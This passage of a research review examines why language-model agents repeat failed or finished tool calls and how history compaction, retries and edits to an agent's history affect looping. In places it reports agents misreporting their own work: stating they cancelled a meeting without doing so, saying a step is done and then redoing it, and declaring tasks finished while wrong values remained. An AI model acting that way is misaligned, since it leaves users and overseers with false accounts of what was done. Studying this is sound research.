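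The same call was about 28 times as likely after two failures as after one, while a third failure added much less. This resembles the pattern Xu, Liu and colleagues found for repeated sentences, where the probability climbs and then levels off. In an agent's history, the probability rises even though every copy of the call comes with an error message.

Removing the text of the failed call had by far the largest effect. Replacing the call with a description of the tool and the type of error, such as a wrongly formatted argument, removed 76% of the rise across all six models. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the text and not from the diagnosis. However, the bare note doesn't help the agent find a better call.

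### What happens when the agent acts freely

In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own actions in the simulated office rather than scoring calls that Gumaan supplied. It used greedy decoding on 24 tasks of up to six steps each. Gumaan compared six harnesses. The standard one keeps the failed call and its error. Three others each make one change: adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls, replacing the call with a description, or deleting the failed step. The last two use a decoder ban, which lets the model begin a call the same way as a failed one but blocks the final token that would complete it.

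| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Standard with "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description in place of the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed step deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Standard with decoder ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description with decoder ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

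Deleting the failed step gave the worst result by a wide margin. Deletion removes the text the model could copy, but it also restores the exact context in which the model chose the failed call. Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same context, so the agent makes the same call again. If an agent first fails at step 2 and never escapes the loop, four of its five failed actions (80%) are repeats. This result depends on greedy decoding, since random sampling could have produced a different call, and it doesn't show whether clean restarts are useful in general.

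The decoder ban cut exact repeats from 31% to 8%, a difference too large to attribute to chance even with 24 tasks. The description cut them to 16%, but that reduction is less certain. Neither raised the number of tasks solved. The description lowered it from ten to eight, although a later passage of the paper says it rose.

One task shows why fewer repeats didn't help. The agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result in a file. It did the conversion, then wrote the same file-writing call, which the harness could not parse, five times. With the ban in place, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Gumaan also counted repeats after sorting the arguments, to catch calls that differed only in their order, but that check misses near repeats like these, which add an argument. The 8% figure therefore leaves out some attempts that were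 no better than a repeat.

On the same task, the description had no effect. The agent wrote the faulty call five times even though the call's text was no longer in the history. It had presumably worked out the same wrong answer each time, as the small models studied by Pipis and colleagues kept making the same choice.

By contrast, the instruction not to repeat failed calls raised the number of tasks solved from ten to fourteen, and the agent wrote fewer tokens per run. Its effect on repeats could easily be due to chance, which fits the earlier finding that it barely changed the probability of the failed call. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the extra successes, but suggests that the instruction may make the model more careful in general.

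Besides repeating actions, this agent had a problem that no change to the record of failures would fix. In 18% of its actions, it wrote ordinary prose instead of a tool call, for example announcing that it had cancelled a meeting without cancelling it.

### Do larger models behave this way?

Gumaan's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models normally used as agents have. Within a model family, the effect shrinks as models get larger. Among the SmolLM2 models, the rise after a failure falls from 23.9 to 18.6 to 13.9 nats. Nearly all of that decline comes from the copying term, so the larger models copy less but don't make better use of the error message.

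A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, an estimate Gumaan reports but rejects. Leaving out any one of the models moves the crossing point to between 20 and 79 billion, a range far beyond the sizes tested. The next section covers evidence from an 8-billion-parameter model that also contrasts with these results. Sinha and colleagues found that training a model to reason removed self-conditioning but making it larger did not, which is a further reason not to rely on size alone.

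Some evidence from larger models suggests that accurate feedback can go along with more looping. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, had OpenAI's o1 choose a robot arm's moves on a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts. Whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the model had to discover these dependencies by trial and error. It received either camera images or an exact description of every part's position. It misread the outcome of about 22% of its moves from the images, compared with 5% with the description. It solved 80% of ten trials with either kind of feedback, but took 15 steps to reach that rate with the exact description and 11 with ordinary colour images.

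Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings were helping. They tested this in a simulation with GPT-4o. After a chosen share of moves, they told the agent the opposite of what had happened. With accurate reports, the agent solved 23.3% of the trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it solved about 2.85 times as many, or roughly two thirds. When the share of false reports rose above 40%, the success rate fell.

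Loops followed the reverse pattern. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop when a sequence of at least three actions occurred twice in one trial. Loops occurred in about 80% of trials with accurate reports, and this figure was about 26% lower when 40% of reports were false. Noise levels with more loops also tended to have lower success rates (correlation −0.69). Their explanation is that a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the agent sees the same state and has no new information to prompt a different action, unless a false report happens to break the pattern.

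This agrees with Gumaan's result that an agent immediately repeats the same call after a failure is deleted, since in both cases the agent gets no new information. But it is not evidence for the copying mechanism, because the false reports changed only what the agent observed, and its earlier actions were presumably still in the history for it to copy. If anything, GPT-4o seems to have responded strongly to its observations, unlike Gumaan's much smaller models. The experiment also covered only one puzzle, with 30 trials at each noise level, and used models that are now old.

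Zenkri and Brock also tested a simple strategy, modelled on how people solve such puzzles, that uses past moves to work out the dependencies. Given the same exact description as o1, it solved the puzzle every time, so the results don't imply that agents should receive worse information.

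## Can a model work out from its history what it has already tried?

Before an agent repeats a call, it should check whether it has already made that call and whether the result would be different now. It can answer the first question by looking for the call in its history. To answer the second, it has to work out the current state of the world from everything that has happened since the earlier call, which is much harder for a language model.

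### Looking up a call and working out a state

Suppose an agent tries to move a file and the call fails because the file is locked. Over the next few steps, three system messages each report that a background job has toggled the lock, without giving its new state. The model can find out whether it has made the call before just by matching the call against the text of its history. But to find out whether a retry would work, it has to start from "locked" and apply the changes in order: unlocked, locked, unlocked. A retry would now succeed, but after one more toggle it would fail again, even though the history would look almost the same.

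In general, if s is the state and e is an event that may change it, the agent has to compute

sₜ = u(sₜ₋₁, eₜ)

for each event in turn, where u is the rule for how events change the state. Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, are poorly suited to this. A transformer can compare the current token with every earlier token at once, which makes lookups easy. But it passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it writes the next token, however many events the history contains. Toggles allow a shortcut, since the model could count them and check whether the number is odd. Other changes don't. If the events swap the contents of boxes, for example, the result depends on the order of the swaps.

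Written reasoning relaxes this limit. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so the model can write down an intermediate result and build on it. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that such tokens extend the serial computation a transformer can do before it answers. The theory concerns growing histories and doesn't predict that a model with dozens of layers will fail after three toggles, so a failure on a short history probably has more to do with what the model learned in training.

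*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes a related weakness. When two histories lead to the same state, a language model may still respond differently to them because their wording or order differs. Its choice should be the same, because the current state (or a probability for each possible state, if the agent can't observe it fully) contains everything an agent needs from its history to choose well. The model also has to work out the state from the raw text again at every call.

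### The file-lock experiment

Mouseli and Moayedi turned the locked-file problem into an experiment with two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent managed three log files and a report. It had to move every unlocked log file to an archive, leave locked files alone and make sure the report was locked at the end. The first observation showed which files were locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggled a random lock, and the next observation named the file but not whether it was now locked. The agent had at most eight turns. All its commands and observations stayed in view, so it always had enough information to work out the state of every lock.

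Reasoning before a command could help this agent by giving the model extra computation when it needs it, and keeping earlier reasoning in context could help by giving it notes to consult. Mouseli and Moayedi varied the two separately and measured how many of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. They also ran Qwen3-8B on a longer version of the task with 16 turns and seven toggles.

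| Reasons before each command | Earlier reasoning in view | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Yes | No | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reasoning at the time of the command. Earlier reasoning added little in the short version but helped in the long one, and it also helped agents that couldn't do any new reasoning. On 400 saved decisions per model, keeping earlier reasoning visible cut commands aimed at locked files from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B, partly because the agents tried to move fewer files.

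Notes can do harm when the state changes after the agent writes them. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 histories per model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then added a toggle that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with its notes in view and in 10 without them. Fresh reasoning made the agent more responsive to the change, but it still moved the locked file in 21 cases with its notes in view. In all 21, the background job had also toggled the same file earlier in the run. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with its place in the history cut these errors from 26 to 13, which suggests that the agent had confused the two toggles.

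The experiment also shows directly that looking up whether a file is locked is easier than working it out. Mouseli and Moayedi asked the models whether each file was locked and compared the probabilities they gave to "locked" and "unlocked". The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen locked file as more likely to be locked than a randomly chosen unlocked one, so guessing gives 50%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 99% on files whose lock had not changed since the history last stated it. After an odd number of toggles it scored 28%, worse than guessing, because it tended to repeat the outdated value. Reasoning raised this to 77%. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 85% to 56%, and reasoning did not help.

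### Why the right answer did not always lead to the right action

If working out the state were the only difficulty, an agent given the state should do well. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this on 400 saved histories per model. They placed an accurate table of every file's lock and location right before the command and let the model answer without reasoning. They compared this with giving the model no help and with letting it reason for itself.

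| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: attempts on locked files | Qwen3.5-9B: attempts on locked files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Accurate state table | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The table lowered the error rate per attempt, but it also led the agents to attempt more than twice as many moves, so the number of errors did not fall meaningfully for either model. With the table in view, Qwen3-8B distinguished locked files from unlocked ones perfectly when asked, yet it often moved the locked ones. Extra text alone didn't help either, since a string of dots as long as the model's reasoning left the error rate about the same.

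Most of Qwen3-8B's errors in ordinary runs without reasoning did not involve toggles. Of the 112 times it tried to move or delete a locked log file, 106 involved a file that the history had last described as locked and that no event had toggled since. This weakens the study as evidence that state tracking is the main difficulty for agents. It suggests that reasoning also helps the model connect a known fact to what the task allows.

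Mouseli and Moayedi found further support for this using pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. When they gave Qwen3-8B the reasoning it had written for the other history in the pair, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, compared with none when it used the reasoning it had written for the current history. When they edited just the reasoning's statements about the lock, the move changed in only one pair. The agent mostly followed the reasoning's conclusion about what to do, even when that conclusion no longer matched the facts stated in the same text.

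The same may hold for failed calls. An agent might have the failure in its history, and even report it correctly when asked, but still repeat the call. The file-lock study didn't test repeated calls, though, and both models it tested came from one developer.

### Stating that a step is done, then doing it again

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, found larger models redoing finished work. Their agents carried out the steps of a purchasing project as a user requested them. To perform a step, the agent wrote a line containing the step's code and the work-order number from the user's request. In what they call trap turns, the user mentioned a finished step again and gave a new work-order number, but did not ask the agent to redo the step. For instance, the user might bring up the delivery insurance after the agent had obtained the certificate.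 The correct response was to confirm that the step was done.

To see what went wrong, Zhang and colleagues returned to 248 trap turns from runs by Qwen3-235B and 227 from runs by Qwen3.6-35B. They kept the earlier history fixed and sampled eight replies to each. Qwen3-235B repeated the step in 21% of replies and Qwen3.6-35B in 47%.

The two models made different mistakes. With greedy decoding, Qwen3.6-35B redid the step on 103 trap turns. In 58 of these replies, it wrote that the step was already done and that it would not book a new work order, then wrote the line that booked one. Qwen3-235B redid 52 steps, and in 42 cases it never mentioned that the step was done. It checked that the step's prerequisites were complete, but not whether the step itself still needed doing. Adding an accurate checklist to the user's message halved Qwen3-235B's rate of redoing steps, to 10%, but made no difference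 to Qwen3.6-35B's.

The smaller model's behaviour resembles a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model works out the right action but takes another. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) reports that Schmied and colleagues (2025) found this gap in language models playing tic-tac-toe and bandit games, where a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The models also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in their context. Training models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning reduced both problems but did not remove them.

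However, the task's format probably caused most of the contradictions in Qwen3.6-35B's replies. The line that performed a step was also the natural way to refer to it, so a model that meant to cite a work order could book one by accident. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with real tool calls, Qwen3.6-35B redid the step in only 2% of replies. Qwen3-235B still did so in 9%, but its typical mistake in the text version was a missing check, which is not a gap between knowing and acting. The file-lock study gives better evidence of such a gap, because the agent's command was unambiguous and it moved files it could correctly identify as locked.

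### What happens when the record disappears

Chen and colleagues measured how much an agent relies on the record of its own calls. They took 300 points from Qwen3-8B's compacted runs in CodeGym and sampled the next action eight times at each point, both with and without the most recent call and its result in the history. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore find its last call in its history and usually avoids repeating it.

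Next, Chen and colleagues chose 150 points at which the agent had actually looped. At these points, the agent repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record and 43.3% without it. Rewording the record had little effect. The agent repeated the call in 17.6% of samples when a single sentence gave the call and its result, 16.5% when that sentence was part of the summary, and 18.9% when the history contained the returned value but didn't mention that the agent had made the call.

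These tests address the lookup question, but another comes closer to testing whether a call would return a different result now. Chen and colleagues compared 150 looping points, taken from other runs, with 80 points where the same call had earlier returned something different, so repeating it was reasonable. They sampled the next action from several versions of each history.

| History shown to the agent | Makes the call when it would be a loop | Makes the call when a retry is reasonable |
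|---|---|---|
| Up to just before the call first ran | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Up to just after it first ran | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Up to the later decision | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Up to the later decision, with the record deleted | 53.3% | 64.8% |

Right after making a call, the agent almost never repeated it in either group. At the later decision, it was about three times as likely to repeat the call when a retry was reasonable as when it was pointless. It seems to have picked up something from the steps in between about whether the result would change, so Qwen3-8B has some ability to answer the second question. That ability is far from reliable, since the agent still chose the pointless repeat in one sample out of six and passed up the reasonable retry in about half.

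A small chance of repeating a call adds up over a run. An average compacted run has 15 steps, so a 3.3% chance of a repeat at each step would leave about 40% of runs with at least one. Chen and colleagues found a lower figure, with 25.2% of compacted runs repeating a call that the agent could still see word for word. The 3.3% comes from the easiest case, the agent's most recent call, and the last table suggests that a record has less influence once other steps have followed it.

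### Does the exact wording of the record matter?

Rewording made little difference to Qwen3-8B, but it made the much smaller models in Gumaan's office experiment far less likely to repeat a failed call. Gumaan had planted those failures, though, instead of using the models' own.

Gumaan's later experiments with games show how much this matters. Eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters chose moves in Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. When most of the mistakes were planted, the record again made the failed move more likely on average, though the effect was clear in only four of the models. When the model itself had ranked the failed move among its top three, the record made a repeat less likely.

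The reason appears to be that the record evens out the model's preferences. Once the failed move was in the history, its probability hardly depended on how likely it had been before. Greedy decoding went from never choosing moves that started below 1% to choosing them in 22% of cases. For moves that started above 30%, the rate fell from 91% to 38% with the exact record, but only to 60% with a description of the failure. Gumaan had not planned this analysis, and any change to the context would produce some of the pattern, but the difference between the exact record and the description is harder to attribute to either.

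An agent's real mistakes are moves it favoured, so the games results suggest that even tiny models can benefit from an exact record. In these results, the small models also come closer to the larger ones. The table shows how often agents repeated an action under each kind of record. It includes the trap-turn study, in which Zhang and colleagues rewrote or erased the reply where the agent first took the action.

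| Model and task | What the record contained | Exact record | Reworded | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, simulated office | Failed calls | 31% | 16% | 80% |
| Eight models up to 1.7B, games | Failed moves the model favoured | 32% | 36% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, CodeGym | A completed call | 15.3% | 16.5–18.9% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, purchasing project | A finished step | 47% | 49% | 91% |
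| Qwen3-235B, purchasing project | A finished step | 21% | 36% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B, the same with tool calls | A finished step | 9% | 8% | 13% |

The rates measure slightly different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Deleting the record led to the most repeats in every row, although the difference was small with real tool calls. Rewording the record halved repeats in the office, perhaps by chance, and made little difference in most other rows. For Qwen3-235B in the text version, rewording increased repeats, perhaps because the model used the original line as its sign that the step was done.

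Model size can't be singled out as the cause, because too much else differs between the rows. The small models used greedy decoding, while Qwen3-8B was sampled at temperature 0.7. The tasks also differ. The small models' records contained failures, whereas those in the last three rows contained successes, which give the agent a different reason not to repeat the action. Gumaan planned to test a 7-billion-parameter model but lacked the computing resources.

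To settle the question, researchers could give the same tasks to every size of one model family, such as Qwen3, which runs from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. They would pause each run after a call that the model itself had chosen, covering both failed and successful calls. They would then continue the run with either the exact record of that call, a description of it or no record of it, using both greedy decoding and random sampling. Besides counting repeats, they would check whether the next call was correct, since a model can avoid a repeat by making a new mistake. If the exact record caused extra repeats only in the smallest models, with both decoding methods, size would be the explanation. If it caused none even in the smallest models, the harm in the office experiment probably came from planting mistakes that the models would not have made themselves.

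## What happens when the history is shortened, corrected or cleared?

An agent is much more likely to repeat a call when it can't see a record of the first one, and harnesses often remove such records. They summarise the history to save space, clear it so the agent can start over, or rewrite a mistake before another model takes over. None of this changes what the agent's earlier actions did to files, databases or accounts.

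### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that harnesses usually compact the history when it fills 90 to 95% of the context window. Harnesses differ in what they keep word for word alongside the summary, such as the latest turns or the files the agent is working on. Some also clear old tool results but keep the calls, so the agent can see that it ran a search but not what the search returned. One reason to compact earlier is that models use long inputs less reliably, which *Context Compaction Theory* calls context rot.

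Chen and colleagues used a 4,096-token limit in CodeGym, far below the million tokens that some current models accept. The low limit makes the effect on looping easy to measure, but an agent in ordinary use would lose its records much less often.

### Compaction and loop rates

With the full history, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its CodeGym runs. Summarising the history at 4,096 tokens raised this to 57.3%, and summarising at 2,048 tokens raised it to 64.7%. Dropping old messages at 4,096 tokens without a summary raised it to 65.3%. The other models mostly followed the same pattern, though the harness summarised at 1,400 tokens for the Gemini models because their runs were shorter.

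| Model | Loop rate with full history | Loop rate with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

Summaries also lowered task success by about nine percentage points for the two larger Qwen3 models and by nearly seven for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B did not do worse on either measure, and the results don't explain why.

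The Gemini rows understate the effect of compaction because they include short runs that never reached the limit. Chen and colleagues' main comparison for Gemini 3.1 Pro overstates it because the two loop rates cover different tasks. The rate was 21.3% with the full history on all tasks and 61.9% on the 139 longer tasks where compaction took place, a 2.9-fold rise. On those 139 tasks, the rate with the full history was 33.1%, so compaction made loops about 1.9 times as common. The corresponding ratio was 1.4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash and 1.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

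Qwen3-8B's extra loops came from repeating calls that the harness had summarised. About a quarter of its compacted runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context, which is close to its loop rate with the full history. Another 32.1% repeated only calls that had been summarised, even though the harness had told the model to keep executed actions and their results when summarising. Summaries designed to list past actions did little better, as the next section describes.

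Some of these loops may have been sensible. If a summary has dropped a search result that the agent needs, the agent is right to search again, even though the step counts as a loop. The loop rate under compaction therefore includes both agents that ignore a record they have and agents that must repeat a step to recover information they have lost.

### What changes right after a summary

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how an agent continued with and without compacted history. The agent ran on the open model MiniMax-M3 in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, such as email, that an agent operates by writing code. At 590 points where the harness had compacted the history, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions. Some continuations used the context from just before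 compaction, and others used the new summary and the latest turn. Differences in task length can't distort this comparison, because both versions start from the same point in the same run.

With the summary, the agent made 0.108 more blocked or failed actions at its first step, about one more in every nine continuations. Exact repeats of earlier calls rose by 0.031 at the first step and by more at the second. Min and colleagues think the agent first loses track of where it was and runs into errors, then goes back to collect what it needs. Their count of repeats includes every such call, whatever it returned, so it doesn't distinguish wasted steps from necessary ones either.

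They also found that summaries made the agent worse at recognising that it had finished. They took the last decision of each run and sampled ten possible next actions from different versions of the history. Under a limit of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples with a summary, 66.6% with the full history, and 77.2% with only the most recent messages, kept word for word. The last few calls and results seem to be a better sign of where the agent is in the task than a summary, even though a summary may list everything it has done.

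This may be why summaries were often no better in AppWorld than truncation, which drops the oldest messages. At limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, the agent solved at least as many tasks with truncation as with summaries. Summaries were better only at the tightest limit, where the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with them and 42.2% without. In CodeGym, however, Qwen3-8B solved 18.0% of tasks with truncation at 4,096 tokens and 25.1% with summaries. Dropping information does less harm in AppWorld because agents can look up most of it again.

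### Is the lost plan to blame?

Agents often write a plan early in a task, so a shortened history may no longer contain it. Mehta and Datta (2026) tested whether keeping the plan was enough in *Plans Fade Fast*. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on ALFWorld's household games 150 times for each way of managing the history.

| What the agent could see | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
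| Instructions and the four latest messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

This work doesn't show that removing plans sharply hurts performance, although Chen and colleagues cite it for that claim. Dropping the older messages hurt performance, but those messages also held every earlier action and observation, and putting the plan back didn't help. Mehta and Datta themselves say that the drop can't be attributed to the missing plan. In a household game, an agent that has forgotten which cupboards it has searched will probably search them again, and a plan written before the search doesn't record which ones were empty. However, the experiment didn't count repeated actions, so it doesn't show that they caused the drop.

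### Does it matter for stronger models?

The newest models also repeat themselves more under compaction, but they seem to lose little accuracy. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,514 data-analysis tasks to seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Compaction replaced the agent's history with a short working memory that the agent rewrote after every step. The researchers sorted the models into three groups based on their behavior without compaction. Repeated actions became more common in all three groups, while average accuracy changed by at most two percentage points in any group.

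The number of extra steps could still be large. GPT-5.5 normally took five to seven calls to answer a question about which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. With compaction, it had recorded the same answer by its ninth call, then took about 300 more actions "verifying" it. This is one striking run, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but it resembles MiniMax-M3's trouble recognising a finished task.

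Salle and colleagues ran coding agents on long projects, such as reproducing machine-learning papers, and varied the compaction limit from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The limit made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on the paper-reproduction tasks with a limit of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with 260,000 or more. The tests covered only a few tasks with two runs each, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

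Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the agents' files. A coding agent that forgets what it wrote can read it again from disk, but rules given only in the conversation had no such backup. In one benchmark, the instructions contained three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

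A failed attempt is often more like one of those rules than like code, because a command that ended in an error may leave nothing on disk. A summary that omits the command can then remove the only evidence that the agent tried it. Good scores on coding benchmarks therefore don't show that agents remember their failures. Salle and colleagues measured scores and the loss of rules, but not whether agents repeated actions.

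*CompAct-Bench* (2026) gives a more direct sign that failures get lost in summaries. Its tasks are ones that an agent had solved without compaction. When agents had to continue from a summary, they succeeded only 68.5% of the time, even with the best summarising model. Part of that drop may be due to chance, since an agent that solves a task once won't always solve it again. But the case studies include agents that reopened an option they had already ruled out, and summaries that kept a fact but changed its status, for example from open to settled.

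### Does a failed attempt contaminate the next one?

Compaction removes old records to save space. A harness can also clear them after an agent fails a whole task, so that the agent can start again without seeing its failed attempt. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) uses a simple probability model to argue that the harness should always do this.

In the model, a task has T steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε₀. If the attempt fails, its record stays in the context and "contaminates" the next one, so each step now fails with a higher probability ε₁. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

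p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ for the first attempt and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ for any later one

and the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

P(K) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

If the harness clears the context before each retry, p₀ takes the place of p₁ and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ.

Yang applied this model to results from Verdent, a company that makes a coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the agent solved 76.1% on the first attempt (pass@1) and 81.2% within three attempts (pass@3). If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6% within three. The model gives 81.2% only if p₁, the chance that an attempt succeeds after a failure, is 0.113. Assuming eight steps per task, the error rate per step would then be 0.034 on the first attempt and 0.239 after a failure, or 7.1 times as high.

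Yang reports an almost perfect match between the model and the data, which was nearly guaranteed because the model had one unknown, p₁, and one number to fit it to. Any pass@3 between 76.1% and 98.6% would have matched. The ratio of 7.1 also depends on the assumed eight steps. With a single step, the same data would give 3.7.

The larger problem is that differences in task difficulty produce the same gap, even when nothing has contaminated the retries. If an agent always solves the same 75% of its tasks and never solves the other 25%, it will still have solved only 75% after three attempts. The formula for independent attempts predicts 1 − 0.25³ = 98.4%.

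A slightly less extreme mix reproduces both of Verdent's figures. If the agent can solve 81.2% of the issues, with a 93.7% chance of success at each attempt, and cannot solve the rest, then pass@1 is 76.1% and pass@3 is 81.2%. This explanation has two unknowns, as Yang's does, and fits equally well without assuming any contamination.

Yang doesn't rule out task difficulty as the reason Verdent fell short of the prediction for independent attempts. The same paper includes results for two other coding agents whose retries each started from scratch, so no earlier failure could have affected them. Both fell even further short than Verdent. One solved 49.5% of issues within five attempts instead of the predicted 86.7%, and the other solved 44.1% instead of 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to task difficulty and lists difficulty among the things the model leaves out, but doesn't apply the same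 explanation to Verdent's results.

It isn't clear whether Verdent's agent could see its failed attempts. The *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't specify what stayed in the context between them. Another version, the *SWE-bench Verified Report*, compares the attempts to "trials and rollbacks in isolated worktrees", which are separate working copies of the code. If anything, this suggests that the agent started fresh each time.

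The running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues showed that contamination does occur, since wrong answers in the history can make a model less accurate even when difficulty is held constant. But we can't tell from Verdent's figures how large the effect is for coding agents. A visible failure can also stop an agent from repeating the mistake, as it did for the small agent in Gumaan's office experiment. Once the harness deleted each failure, 80% of that agent's failed actions were repeats. Yang's advice to clear the context depends on the assumption that a visible failure can only do harm.

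### A trial of fresh contexts

To measure contamination, researchers would need to retry the same tasks with and without the failed attempt in view. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, ran a trial that comes fairly close. They used four issues from SymPy, a Python mathematics library, on which an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna tended to get stuck writing invalid tool calls. In the ordinary setup, the run ended after three invalid responses in a row. In the other, the harness discarded the conversation at that point but kept the edited code, then gave a new instance of the model the original issue and a short summary of which files had changed. Each group had 20 attempts, with at most 60 model calls per attempt.

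| Outcome | Ordinary setup | Fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the issue | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ended after repeated invalid calls | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ran out of calls | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mean cost | $0.038 | $0.059 |

The fresh context changed how the runs failed but did not lead to more successes, and it raised the cost by 56.7%. The invalid-call failures disappeared partly because the harness restarted the conversation where it would otherwise have stopped the run.

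This suggests that a cluttered conversation was not the only thing holding the agent back. It is weak evidence about fresh contexts in general, because the four issues were very hard for this model. The agent had succeeded only once in 40 earlier attempts, ten at each issue. The new instance also inherited the old one's edits, which may have been wrong, with almost no explanation of them. Restoring the code as well would have been a different test. A later section discusses whether a monitor should order such a restart.

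### Correcting the history without correcting the world

A harness might do better by correcting a mistake than by hiding it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) show that how the harness corrects the mistake matters a great deal. Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, using tools to find the right value for each slot. They froze 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history in different ways, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The wrong value was still in the grid every time. They scored the new model on up to three unfinished slots, usually including the one with the wrong value.

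| History given to the new model | Slots filled correctly |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a true note that names the mistake and gives the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten so that the agent appears to have entered the right value | 43.7% |

The true note and the rewritten history both contain the right value, but the note helped and the rewrite did harm. If copying were the main influence, the rewrite should have helped, because it shows the right value in what looks like the agent's own successful call. A more natural explanation is that the new model treated the slot as finished and left the wrong value in place. That can't account for the whole loss, because nearly two thirds of it came from other slots the edit hadn't touched. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

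Much of the note's benefit came from including the right value, which a real harness usually doesn't know. In a separate set of runs, a note with only the right value produced 11.7 of the 16.5 percentage points gained. A note that pointed out the mistake without correcting it had no clear effect. So the experiment supports telling an agent what is known about a mistake, but it doesn't show that marking an action as wrong is enough.

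The mismatch between history and grid also arises without anyone editing the history. In the original runs, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases (37%), the grid contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as set.

### When a success message helps

In their second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped AppWorld runs right after the agent had changed the database. They then either kept or undid the change, and either kept the success message in the agent's history or replaced it with an error saying that no data had changed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each of the four combinations on 65 tasks.

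| Message in the history | Task success if the change was undone | Task success if the change was kept |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A success message helped only when the change had been made. When it hadn't, the success message lowered task success by 17 points compared with the failure message. Success rates were highest in the two combinations where the history was true. Agents correctly told that an action had failed came within about three points of those correctly told that it had worked, because they could repeat the action.

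Six more models completed the same test, bringing the total to eight. For six of the eight, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6, the message's effect clearly depended on the state of the database. The evidence was weaker for GPT-5, and there was no clear effect for the much older GPT-4o mini.

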